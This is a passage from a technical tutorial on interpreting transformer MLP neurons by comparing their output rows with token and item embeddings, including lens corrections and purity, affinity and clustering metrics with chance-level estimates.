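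A "California" neuron in the last layer did the opposite. After "I live in", the probability of "California" rose to about 1 when Davies fixed the neuron at a strongly *negative* value. Davies calls this curious, but it makes sense if the up-projection shows what a neuron detects and the output row points the other way. Gerstner and Schütze found that in the last layers of all 12 gated models they studied, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input vector and its output row was negative. (A slightly negative gate on that prompt would also explain the reversal.)

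They also found that in Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of neurons have an output row close to either input vector (absolute cosine above 0.5). For the other three quarters, decoding the up-projection reveals little about what the neuron adds.

### Choosing the reference table

The output embedding table is the right one for finding what a neuron promotes, because the model uses it to compute scores. The input table shows which tokens the row resembles as they enter the first block. The input table may be more informative about an early neuron, since the layers just after it also receive vectors close to the input embeddings.

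In a tied model, the input and output embedding tables are the same. Shirkavand and colleagues compare output rows with the input embeddings of text tokens, which makes no difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B because it is tied. The same code would measure something different in the untied 7B version, where the two tables differ. A model's configuration file normally states whether the tables are tied, and comparing a few rows of each confirms it.

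Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings affects the choice of layers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* studies layers 4 and 18 in Gemma-2, which ties them. In Llama-3.1, which doesn't, it studies layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream is closest to the output table.

For items, output rows should be compared with the vector that the model actually uses. In one of the recommenders that Shirkavand and colleagues tested, each item's embedding is the sum of a learned vector and one computed from the item's title and category, so a comparison with the learned vector alone would leave out the title and category component.

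Some entries should be left out of the token and item tables. Many vocabularies contain tokens that rarely occurred in training, often called glitch tokens, and some have embeddings of extreme length. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* excludes known glitch tokens because its search for groups of related tokens otherwise keeps finding them. Items that almost nobody bought may cause a similar problem, since training has barely changed their embeddings from their random starting values. If the same strange entries appear at the top of many unrelated lists, they should probably be removed from the table.

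### Including the final normalization

Before the output head, most models normalize the residual stream. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the stream $x$ by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate $c$ by a learned gain $g_c$. The score of token $w$ is then

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \sum_c e_{w,c}\, g_c\, x_c.$$

The division affects all tokens equally and cannot change their order, but the gains can. Take an output row $(1, 1)$ and gains of 2 and 0.5:

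| Token | Output embedding | Score without gains | Score with gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 3) | 4 | 3.5 |
| bus | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |

Applying the gains changes the top-ranked word from "coffee" to "bus". The simplest fix is to multiply every output embedding by the gains once, before any comparison. Some libraries, such as TransformerLens, can do this when they load a model. If they have, multiplying again would apply the gains twice.

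LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. The comparison should subtract the output row's average too, but omit the bias, which is the same whichever neurons are active and would push the same tokens up every list. Geva and colleagues found only modest changes from normalization in GPT-2, but the effect in another model depends on how unequal its gains are.

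### Dot product or cosine

The dot product of two vectors grows with their lengths. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1. The two can rank items differently, as here for the output row $(1, 1)$:

| Item | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone case | (6, 1) | 6.1 | 7 | 0.81 |
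| tripod | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 | 1.00 |

The phone case has the larger dot product only because its embedding is long. The tripod's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the row.

The dot product is better for predicting what a neuron promotes, since the model itself uses it. If the neuron is active, it raises the phone case's score more than the tripod's. However, a few long embeddings can dominate most of the lists. Cosine avoids this and puts different neurons on the same scale, so it is better for finding what a row resembles. But it gives full weight to very short embeddings, even though their directions may be mostly noise. Shirkavand and colleagues use cosine.

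There is also a more basic objection to cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when the model's predictions are not. They study a simple recommender that approximates a table $X$ of users and items by $XAB^\top$. Each row of $XA$ is a user's vector, each row of $B$ is an item's vector, and their dot product is the predicted score. Now let $D$ be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, and replace $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$. Then

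$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top,$$

so every prediction stays the same. The item vectors have changed, however, and so have the angles between them. Two items with vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every item vector, and halving it for every user, gives $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Doubling the second coordinate instead gives −0.6. All three models recommend the same items to the same people.

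When a model has as many dimensions as items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Whether $D$ is free depends on how training penalizes large weights. If the penalty applies only to the product $AB^\top$, every $D$ gives the same training loss. If it applies to the user and item vectors separately, the cosines are fixed, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are good measures of similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, the item cosines differed greatly between scalings.

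Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is a mismatch between training and measurement. If a suitable training objective keeps all embeddings at length 1, $D$ can no longer be chosen freely. That is correct, but it doesn't help with models already trained on dot products, such as most language models and the recommender of Shirkavand and colleagues. Normalizing their embeddings after training doesn't help either, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths.

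The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep ones. The final gains of an untied transformer create the same freedom. Doubling a coordinate in every output embedding and halving the matching gain would leave every score unchanged but alter the cosines between output rows and raw embeddings. Multiplying the gains into the table first removes this particular ambiguity, which is another reason to do it. A tied model has less freedom because changing the table also changes the model's input.

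I would still distrust a result that appears with cosine and vanishes with the dot product.

 

### Subtracting the mean embedding

Embeddings often share a direction, a property called anisotropy. Any output row with a large component along that direction looks similar to all of them. Suppose the mean embedding is $(10, 0)$, two tokens have the embeddings $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and the output row is $(3, 1)$. The cosines are 0.98 and 0.91, so the row seems close to both tokens. Subtracting the mean from both embeddings changes the cosines to 0.32 and −0.32.

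Centering the embeddings, which means subtracting their mean $\mu$ from each one, doesn't change a ranking by dot product with an output row $v$. Since $(e_w - \mu)\cdot v = e_w\cdot v - \mu\cdot v$, every token's score shifts by the same amount, which also leaves the softmax unchanged. Centering does affect cosine, because it changes the lengths of the embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a check of whether cosine is reliable for a given text encoder. For an embedding table, a quick test is to compute the average cosine between random pairs of entries. If it is near zero, centering will make little difference.

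If all item embeddings share a direction that word embeddings lack, subtracting the item mean from them removes part of the difference between the modalities. This is harmless when comparing items with each other, but it distorts comparisons between items and words. Subtracting one common mean from both the item and word tables preserves the difference.

### Looking at both ends of the ranking

A neuron with a negative coefficient promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. This happens mostly in gated layers, but Geva and colleagues also found negative coefficients among the ten largest contributions in GPT-2, which has no gates.

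A few neurons from layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B show what such lists look like. The table gives the five tokens with the largest dot products in absolute value, using the raw output table without the final gains:

| Neuron | Tokens | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | coming, Coming, Coming, coming, Up | 0.312 |
| 14 | det, det, Det, Det, DET | 0.225 |
| 13 | disconnected, connection, connect, 负, disconnect | 0.087 |
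| 0 | hazi, unders, Lak, OK, igrants | 0.080 |

Taking absolute values hides the sign, so the table doesn't show whether a positive coefficient on neuron 6 promotes "coming" or suppresses it. The repeated entries are separate tokens for the same word, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, so four of neuron 6's five tokens are evidence for one word rather than a broader concept. Neuron 13 has a clear theme, but its largest value is barely above that of neuron 0, whose list looks random, so a cutoff on the top score would discard both.

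*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* measures the kurtosis of a neuron's scores across the whole vocabulary. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, divided by the fourth power of their standard deviation. It is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. Among neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts, the median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. High kurtosis is a reasonable sign that a neuron's token list is worth reading, but it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens matter.

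The most direct way to find out is to run the model on ordinary text and record the coefficients. Gerstner and Schütze did this with 20 million tokens for their case studies. For many neurons, the largest coefficient of one sign was much larger in magnitude than the largest of the other sign, and the stronger side was often easier to interpret.

The weights alone also give a hint, because in a gated layer the gate mostly controls whether the neuron is active and the linear input sets the sign. The kurtosis paper therefore splits the token groups in the linear input vector by sign and writes two descriptions of each neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations. It also tests whether repeatedly taking the top tokens and masking them can separate a neuron's meanings. On Gemma-2 this did no better than chance, so reading further down a mixed list is unlikely to separate them.

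Shirkavand and colleagues use only the nearest items. Their base model has gated layers, so some neurons may work mainly with negative coefficients. For those neurons, the nearest items are the ones they suppress.

### Why early layers fail the comparison

Comparing an output row with embeddings assumes that the row reaches the output head unchanged. The residual stream carries it there, but every later layer can also use it as input, and a row in an early layer may matter mainly through its effect on those later layers.

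The logit lens makes the same assumption about the whole stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$. With $W_U$ for the output table, its formula is

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Ranking tokens by an output row does this for one neuron's contribution. It works as well as it does because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the meaning of a direction stable. But training doesn't require that stability. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how the stream's statistics differ more between layers that are further apart.

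The tuned lens tries to correct for the drift. It learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ for each layer, trained so that $W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$ comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens does. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each lens ranks the correct next token first in a 12-layer model:

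| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The correction more than doubles accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy at layer 3 is still far below the final 39%. Most of that gap probably exists because the model has not yet computed its prediction, and a change of coordinates cannot fix that.

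The results for individual components are similar. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the vectors that single units write in the middle layers look like noise when decoded with the raw output table. A learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in those layers from about 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

To apply a tuned lens to an output row $v$, one ranks tokens by $e_w \cdot A_\ell v$ and drops the bias, which does not depend on the neuron. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) does the same for attention heads. One limit it notes is that a vector still scores low if it favors the answer only after a later feed-forward layer transforms it.

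Another weakness of the tuned lens is that it learns correlations. If a direction for "Texas" usually precedes the answer "Austin", the lens may translate it as "Austin". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces the Jacobian lens to avoid this. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. It ranks tokens for an output row $v$ by $e_w \cdot J_\ell v$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

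*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens for a direction in this way and reports the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made matrices for some models. Even with this correction, the readings are still mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

The Claude study also gives a reason to expect only modest results from single neurons. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer amplified the Jacobian lens's token directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the output rows of single neurons only about as much as random directions.

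The tuned lens's learned correction does not always help. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the raw logit lens and the tuned lens to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a fixed vector to the residual stream would have the most effect. The raw lens identified the best or nearly the best layer for four of five kinds of task, and the tuned lens did so for only one. An active neuron also adds a fixed vector, so the raw table is a sensible default in late layers. In middle layers, the raw table is worth comparing with a Jacobian lens.

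A lens fitted to the original language model has to be refitted for a recommender, using sequences that contain items. Fine-tuning has changed the model, and the original lens was fitted without item tokens.

### The procedure in pseudocode

The code below assumes a PyTorch model with RMSNorm. With LayerNorm, one also subtracts each row's own average before scoring.

```
rows  = down_proj.weight.T           # neurons x d
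table = output_embeddings            # tokens or items x d
table = remove_unused_entries(table)
table = table * final_norm.gain      # skip if already folded in

if lens is available:                # optional, for middle layers
    rows = rows @ J[layer].T

if use_cosine:
    table = table - common_mean      # optional
    table = table / length(table)    # each entry to length 1
    rows  = rows / length(rows)

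scores = rows @ table.T              # neurons x entries

for each neuron i:
    top    = k entries with the highest scores[i]
    bottom = k entries with the lowest scores[i]
    sign   = usual sign of the neuron's large coefficients on sample text
    report top, bottom, sign
```

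## How to compute modality affinity, category purity and the clustered fraction

A person can read the list of nearest items for one neuron, but not for every neuron in a model, so Shirkavand and colleagues summarize each neuron with an affinity score, a purity score and a yes-or-no label. They compute all three from the cosine similarities between the neuron's output row and the embeddings in two tables, one for items and one for text tokens.

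### The formulas

Let $w$ be an output row. Write $S_{\text{items}}(w)$ for its $k$ highest cosine similarities to items, and $S_{\text{text}}(w)$ for its $k$ highest similarities to text tokens. The modality affinity is

$$a(w) = \mathrm{median}\,S_{\text{items}}(w) - \mathrm{median}\,S_{\text{text}}(w).$$

A positive value means that the row is closer to its nearest items than to its nearest text tokens.

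Category purity uses only the items. Take the $k$ nearest items, count how many belong to each category, and divide the largest count by $k$:

$$p(w) = \max_c \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{\,i \in \text{top-}k(w) : \mathrm{cat}(i) = c\,\}\big|.$$

A neuron is clustered if $p(w) \ge \tau$ for a chosen threshold $\tau$, and the clustered fraction is the share of a layer's neurons that are clustered.

Shirkavand and colleagues set $k = 20$ and $\tau = 0.5$. By their formula, a neuron counts as clustered if at least 10 of its 20 nearest items share a category, although their description in words requires more than half. For each layer, they report the mean and median of affinity and purity, along with the clustered fraction. In the model with an item expert, they use that expert's output rows.

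The paper doesn't explain why affinity uses only the top of each ranking, but in an average over the whole table, a strong match with a few items would barely affect the result. The average cosine between a row and every item equals the dot product of the normalized row with the average of the normalized item embeddings, so it compares the row with a single vector. In the study's Amazon Arts catalog of 9,416 items, a row with a cosine of 0.8 to 20 items and 0 to the rest would have an average of only 0.0017.

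The median of the top 20 similarities is halfway between the 10th and 11th highest, so one extreme entry, such as a glitch token, hardly changes it.

### One neuron by hand

Here is an invented neuron from a craft shop's recommender, with $k = 5$:

| Rank | Nearest item | Category | Similarity | Nearest text token | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | watercolor set | Painting | 0.46 | paint | 0.41 |
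| 2 | round brush | Painting | 0.43 | brush | 0.33 |
| 3 | sketchbook | Drawing | 0.38 | canvas | 0.30 |
| 4 | table easel | Painting | 0.36 | art | 0.29 |
| 5 | wool yarn | Knitting | 0.31 | color | 0.27 |

The medians are the third values, 0.38 and 0.30, so the affinity is 0.08. Three of the five items belong to Painting, so the purity is 0.6. The neuron therefore counts as clustered at a threshold of 0.5.

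Using means instead of medians would give an affinity of 0.388 − 0.320, or about 0.07, which is nearly the same. But if the top text token were a glitch token with a similarity of 0.90, the text mean would rise to 0.418 and the affinity would become −0.03, reversing the apparent preference. The median-based affinity would stay at 0.08.

### From neurons to a layer

The next table shows the purities of two small layers, again with $k = 5$. Neuron 1 in layer A is the one above.

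| Neuron | Purity in layer A | Clustered? | Purity in layer B | Clustered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes | 0.4 | no |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.4 | no |
| 5 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | no |
| Whole layer | mean 0.56 | 80% | mean 0.64 | 40% |

Layer B has the higher mean purity but half the clustered fraction. Two neurons with perfect purity raise its mean, while the clustered fraction depends on how many neurons reach the threshold, not how far they exceed it. If a study reports only one of these measures, its ranking of the two layers will depend on which one it reports.

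The median purity is 0.6 in layer A and 0.4 in layer B. The median reaches 0.5 only when about half the neurons do, so it partly repeats what the clustered fraction shows. With $k = 20$, purity can take only 20 values, so a 20-bar chart would show the whole distribution.

A layer's mean affinity can also hide differences between its neurons. If the five neurons in layer A have affinities of 0.08, 0.02, −0.05, −0.03 and 0.03, the mean is 0.01. The layer appears to have no preference, even though neuron 1 is closer to items and neuron 3 is closer to text.

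### What the measures leave out

Purity depends on which items are nearest but not on how near they are. If all five item similarities in the worked example were below 0.05, the row would resemble none of the items, but its purity would still be 0.6. Purity should therefore be reported with the item median, which the affinity calculation already produces.

Affinity similarly doesn't measure how close a row is to either items or text. A row with medians of 0.58 and 0.50 has an affinity of 0.08, and so does a row with medians of 0.09 and 0.01, but the first is close to both items and text while the second is close to neither. The calculation doesn't use categories, so a row with high affinity may have nearest items from 20 different categories. The two tables usually differ in size, which shifts affinity even for random rows.

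None of the measures uses the neuron's coefficients. A neuron that never activates counts as much as one that is active on every item.

Purity depends on the item table as well as on the neuron. Loveland, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Item Semantics for Free*, measured purity around item embeddings instead of output rows. Their recommender represents each item by a short series of codes, each with its own embedding. They labeled each first-position code with the most common category among its items, then computed the share of its ten nearest codes with the same label. After the full training procedure, the average share was 0.37 for beauty products and 0.24 for Steam games, only slightly above the value for ten codes drawn at random.

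The embeddings were arranged mainly by popularity. In all five datasets, their five main directions of variation accounted for at least 77% of the differences in log popularity between codes. An output row can still single out one category when the embeddings are arranged this way, but it is less likely to.

Two models trained separately also have different item tables, so a difference in purity between them may come from the tables rather than the neurons. Measuring purity around the items themselves in both models would help to separate these explanations.

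Category labels also miss functions unrelated to categories. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of two recommenders. For movies, each autoencoder had a neuron that responded to popular titles of any kind. The ten movies that activated it most were, on average, in the top 4.4% by popularity in one recommender and the top 1.0% in the other. An output row with the same function could easily have low purity.

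### Choosing k and the threshold

A category with fewer than $k$ items cannot fill the list. If a shop sells eight kinds of loom, a neuron devoted to looms can have at most 8 looms among its 20 nearest items, which gives a purity of 0.4. It doesn't count as clustered unless another category supplies ten items. A small $k$ avoids this but makes purity coarse and too easy to achieve, since every neuron has a purity of 1 at $k = 1$.

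Arviv and colleagues report purity at three list lengths. They define it slightly differently, as the share of a neuron's most strongly activating items that match a label GPT-4.5 chose for the neuron, whether or not it is the most common label. The two recommenders are matrix factorization (MF), which multiplies user and item vectors, and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which combines them with a small network.

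| Neuron | Recommender | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror movies | MF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Country music | MF | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Country music | NCF | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Crime movies | NCF | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the NCF country neuron would count as clustered with 10 or 20 items but not with 50, unless another style of music made up half the list. Arviv and colleagues attribute such declines in purity partly to ambiguous genres and missing labels. The crime neuron, for example, also responds to movies that fit the theme but lack the label. The same neuron can look pure or mixed depending on $k$, so it is worth computing purity at several values.

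Purity is a count divided by $k$, which makes published figures easy to check. With ten items, purity must be a multiple of 0.1. Arviv and colleagues list 0.95 for one "Hardcore" and one "Emo" neuron at ten items, so those two figures can't be simple counts divided by ten.

The threshold of 0.5 has a natural meaning, because a category with more than half the items must be the largest. At exactly 0.5, though, two categories can tie. The formula counts a neuron as clustered if its list has ten brushes and ten balls of yarn, even though the neuron has no single theme. Requiring at least 11 of the 20 items to share a category would exclude it.

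The number of categories also affects the clustered fraction. If a catalog has only two, one of them must supply at least half of any list, so every neuron counts as clustered whatever the model has learned. Plotting the clustered fraction against the threshold reveals such problems and requires no new measurements, because the purities are already known.

### Which categories to count

Suppose a neuron's 20 nearest items are 7 watercolors, 6 acrylics, 4 yarns and 3 beads. Its purity is 7/20, or 0.35. If the shop merges watercolors and acrylics into one category called Paint, that category has 13 of the 20 items, so purity rises to 0.65 and the neuron becomes clustered, even though the model has not changed. Merging categories can never lower purity, because the merged category contains at least as many of the items as either part did.

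Amazon's labels form a path, such as "Beauty > Hair Care > Conditioners". At the first level, every product in the Beauty dataset has the same category, so every neuron has a purity of 1. Loveland and colleagues use a coarse level, which is Hair Care in this example. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, uses the finest label available. Both choices are reasonable, but they would give very different purities for the same neuron.

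Shirkavand and colleagues don't state which category level their purities use, so the absolute values are hard to interpret, although comparing two of their models on the same labels still makes sense. Reporting purity at both a fine and a coarse level would be more informative, since a neuron with low fine purity and high coarse purity probably responds to a broad department.

Many items belong to several categories. Loveland and colleagues use the first genre listed for each film in MovieLens, a standard dataset of movie ratings. MovieLens lists genres alphabetically, so a romantic comedy always counts as a comedy and never as a romance. Consider five films with these genres:

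- Action, Romance
- Action, Thriller
- Comedy, Romance
- Comedy, Romance
- Drama, Romance

If we count only each film's first genre, the purity is 0.4, because Action and Comedy tie at two of the five films each. If we count every genre, it rises to 0.8, because Romance covers four of the films. The higher value describes this list better, but counting every genre also gives each film more chances to match, which raises purity for all neurons. Splitting each film equally between its genres gives every film the same total weight. Romance then gets four halves, or two films out of five, and the purity is again 0.4.

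The games in the Steam dataset have only free-form user tags, so Loveland and colleagues discarded descriptive tags such as "Indie", mapped each game's first remaining tag to one of 11 genres, and excluded games without a usable tag from the purity calculation. Keeping those games in an "Other" category would be a mistake, because a neuron surrounded by them would get a perfect purity score.

Neurons can also be scored without labels. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) adapts a score from image research that averages the pairwise similarity of the items that activate a neuron most, weighting stronger activations more heavily. For output rows, the score could average the similarity between the items nearest each row.

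However, this score should not use the same embeddings that selected the items. Items with a cosine of 0.4 to one row have an average cosine of about 0.16 (0.4 squared) to each other even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the score would partly repeat the item median. Embeddings of the product descriptions from a separate text encoder would give a fairer test.

### Weighting the neurons

A plain average gives each neuron the same weight, even though some contribute far more to the residual stream than others. Suppose the two perfect neurons in layer B contribute a tenth as much as each of the other three. The weighted mean purity is then

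$$\frac{0.1 \cdot 1.0 + 0.1 \cdot 1.0 + 3 \cdot 0.4}{0.1 + 0.1 + 3} \approx 0.44,$$

compared with 0.64 without weights. The weighted clustered fraction falls from 40% to 6%.

The length of a neuron's output row multiplied by the average size of its coefficient is a better weight than the length alone, which is partly arbitrary. In a gated layer, doubling the output row and halving the neuron's linear input vector doubles the length and halves the coefficient, but the product and the neuron's contribution on every input stay the same. The length can be computed without data, while the average coefficient requires running the model on representative sequences. For an item expert, these sequences must contain items, since the expert processes nothing else.

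The unweighted average is still useful for describing what a layer's weights contain. The weighted one is closer to what the layer does.

### Purity as a measure of clustering

Purity comes from research on clustering, where an algorithm sorts documents into groups and a researcher compares the groups with categories assigned by people. *Evaluation of clustering*, part of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, defines purity as the fraction of documents that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The textbook's example has 17 documents in clusters of 6, 6 and 5. The most common categories in these clusters contain 5, 4 and 3 documents, so the purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17, or about 0.71.

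*External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality* (Strehl, 2002) also gives the purity formula for a single cluster, which is the same as the neuron formula if the $k$ nearest items are treated as the cluster. A layer's mean purity corresponds to the purity of the whole clustering because all the lists have the same length.

Neurons' lists can overlap, and some items may appear in none of them, whereas a clustering algorithm usually puts each document in exactly one cluster.

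Purity is known to favor many small clusters, and it reaches 1 when each document has its own cluster. Each neuron's list has a fixed length $k$, so adding neurons doesn't automatically raise the mean purity, but a small $k$ biases it upward.

**Entropy** uses every category's share of a list, not just the largest. If $q_c$ is the share of category $c$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$, which is zero when all the items share one category. For example, with $k = 20$, one neuron's list might have ten brushes and ten yarns, while another's has ten brushes and one item from each of ten other categories. Both neurons have a purity of 0.5, but with natural logarithms their entropies are 0.69 and 1.84. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is 2 for the first neuron and about 6.3 for the second.

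Entropy would therefore distinguish a neuron with two clear themes from one with a single theme and a lot of noise. Strehl divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories and subtracts the result from 1, so that a higher score means a purer cluster. The score then depends on how many categories the catalog has. Entropy is also biased toward small clusters, as purity is, so it would not remove the problem with small $k$.

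**Mutual information** addresses something that neither purity nor entropy can detect in a single list, which is whether different neurons cover different categories. Pick a neuron at random and then one of its $k$ nearest items at random. The mutual information is

$$I = H(\text{category}) - H(\text{category} \mid \text{neuron}).$$

The mutual information between neuron and category is the entropy of all the lists pooled together minus the average entropy of the individual lists. Mean purity is 1 in a layer of four neurons that all list only paints. It is also 1 in a layer where one neuron lists only paints, one only yarns, one only beads and one only paper. The mutual information is zero in the first layer, because knowing the neuron reveals nothing about the category, and 2 bits in the second. This difference matters in a shop where one department dominates, because a layer could get a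 high mean purity just by having many neurons that list that department's products.

Normalized mutual information divides $I$ by the average entropy of the two labelings, here neuron and category, to give a score between 0 and 1. In the 17-document example the score is 0.36, about half the purity. The textbook recommends this measure for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters, and Strehl calls it unbiased.

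Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) later disagreed in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. They point out that a random grouping of a finite set has positive mutual information on average. Putting every object in its own group even gives the maximum possible value before normalization. Normalization adds a second bias because the divisor depends on the grouping being evaluated.

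Strehl notes that random clusterings score zero only in the limit of large samples. Lists of 20 items are far from that limit. Jerdee and colleagues propose a corrected measure that also counts the information needed to describe how the two groupings overlap, and they divide it by the entropy of the true categories alone. A simpler option is adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the average score of random groupings with the same group sizes. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*, a Python function in scikit-learn, warns that the function does not adjust for chance and suggests the adjusted version.

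These functions expect one cluster label per item, so the usable input for a layer has one entry for each pair of neuron and nearby item, and an item is repeated if it appears in several lists. *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* (McDaid, Greene and Hurley, 2011) describes a version for overlapping clusters, but that version is a poor fit because it matches each cluster with the most similar category and rewards clusters that reproduce a category in full.

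Suppose a neuron's 20 nearest items in the Arts catalog all come from a category of 500 items, so its purity is 1. Under the formula of McDaid and colleagues, the list shares no information with the category, because it misses the other 480 items and a rule meant to discard accidental matches discards this one too. But a neuron's list is only the top of a ranking, so it isn't expected to cover the whole category.

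## How high the measures come out by chance

None of the three measures drops to zero when random numbers replace a layer's output rows. Category purity is always above zero because some category is always the most common among a row's 20 nearest items. Modality affinity tends to be negative when a model has more text tokens than items. The clustered fraction of random rows can be almost anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the catalog.

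Shirkavand and colleagues compare trained models with each other and describe no control with random vectors or shuffled labels, so readers have to estimate the chance levels themselves. The estimates below are calculated from stated assumptions, not taken from published results. Anyone who has a model's weights can measure the levels directly.

### Affinity favors the larger table

The cosine between a random row of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and a fixed embedding behaves like a single coordinate of the row. The squares of the row's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. For large $d$, the cosine is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$.

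For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{896}$, or about 0.033. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same dimensions for the previous 0.5B model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens for the tokenizer, 151,665 in total. The stored embedding table has 151,936 rows. The extra 271 rows are padding, which Yang and colleagues attribute to distributed training, and the comparison should leave them out.

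With $k = 20$, about 10.5 of the $N$ entries in a table are above the median, which gives

$$\text{median} \approx \frac{z(10.5/N)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $z(q)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. For the 9,416 items in the Arts catalog, $10.5/N$ is 0.0011, $z$ is 3.06 and the median is 0.102. For the text tokens, $10.5/N$ is 0.00007, $z$ is 3.81 and the median is 0.127. The affinity is 0.102 − 0.127, or about −0.025.

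This row's affinity is negative only because the text table has 16 times as many entries, which makes its best matches better. Under the same assumptions, the affinities of individual random rows have a standard deviation of only about 0.004, so practically all of them are negative. Every neuron in a layer may therefore appear to favor text just because the text table is larger.

The chance level also differs between catalogs. The next table uses the item counts that Shirkavand and colleagues give for five Amazon datasets:

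| Catalog | Items | Item median | Affinity of a random row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 6,250 | 0.098 | −0.029 |
| Arts | 9,416 | 0.102 | −0.025 |
| Sports | 18,357 | 0.109 | −0.019 |
| Toys (2023) | 162,035 | 0.128 | +0.001 |
| Books (2023) | 495,063 | 0.137 | +0.009 |

The Books catalog has more items than the model has text tokens, so random rows appear to favor items. An affinity of −0.01 would be above chance for Arts and below chance for Books.

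Embeddings with more dimensions bring all these values closer to zero. With the 1.5B model's 1,536 dimensions, the Arts figure would be −0.019 instead of −0.025. Raw affinities therefore can't be compared across models of different sizes either.

One remedy is to compare tables of equal size by drawing 9,416 text tokens at random and using only those. Both medians are then about 0.102, and the expected affinity is zero. Averaging over several draws reduces the noise.

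However, the sample keeps on average only about 1.2 of a row's 20 nearest text tokens. A row with a cosine of 0.5 to 20 words about painting and no relation to any other word would have a text median of 0.5 with the full table but only about 0.10 with the sample, so its strong preference for text would disappear. A row with 20 equally close items would keep all of them. For narrow neurons it is better to keep the full tables and subtract the affinity of random rows, which here means adding 0.025. If the two corrections disagree about a layer, many of its rows probably match only a handful of tokens.

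Neither estimate accounts for how the vectors in the tables are distributed. If all the items have a component in a common direction, a random row's cosines with them rise or fall together, and the affinities of random rows vary by much more than 0.004.

### Purity depends on the largest category

For purity, the simplest assumption is that a row's 20 nearest items are independent draws from the catalog. If a category holds a share $q$ of all items, the probability that it supplies at least 10 of the 20 is

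$$\sum_{j=10}^{20}\binom{20}{j}q^j(1-q)^{20-j}.$$

| Category's share of the catalog | At least 10 of 20 | More than 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| 40% | 0.245 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.588 | 0.412 |

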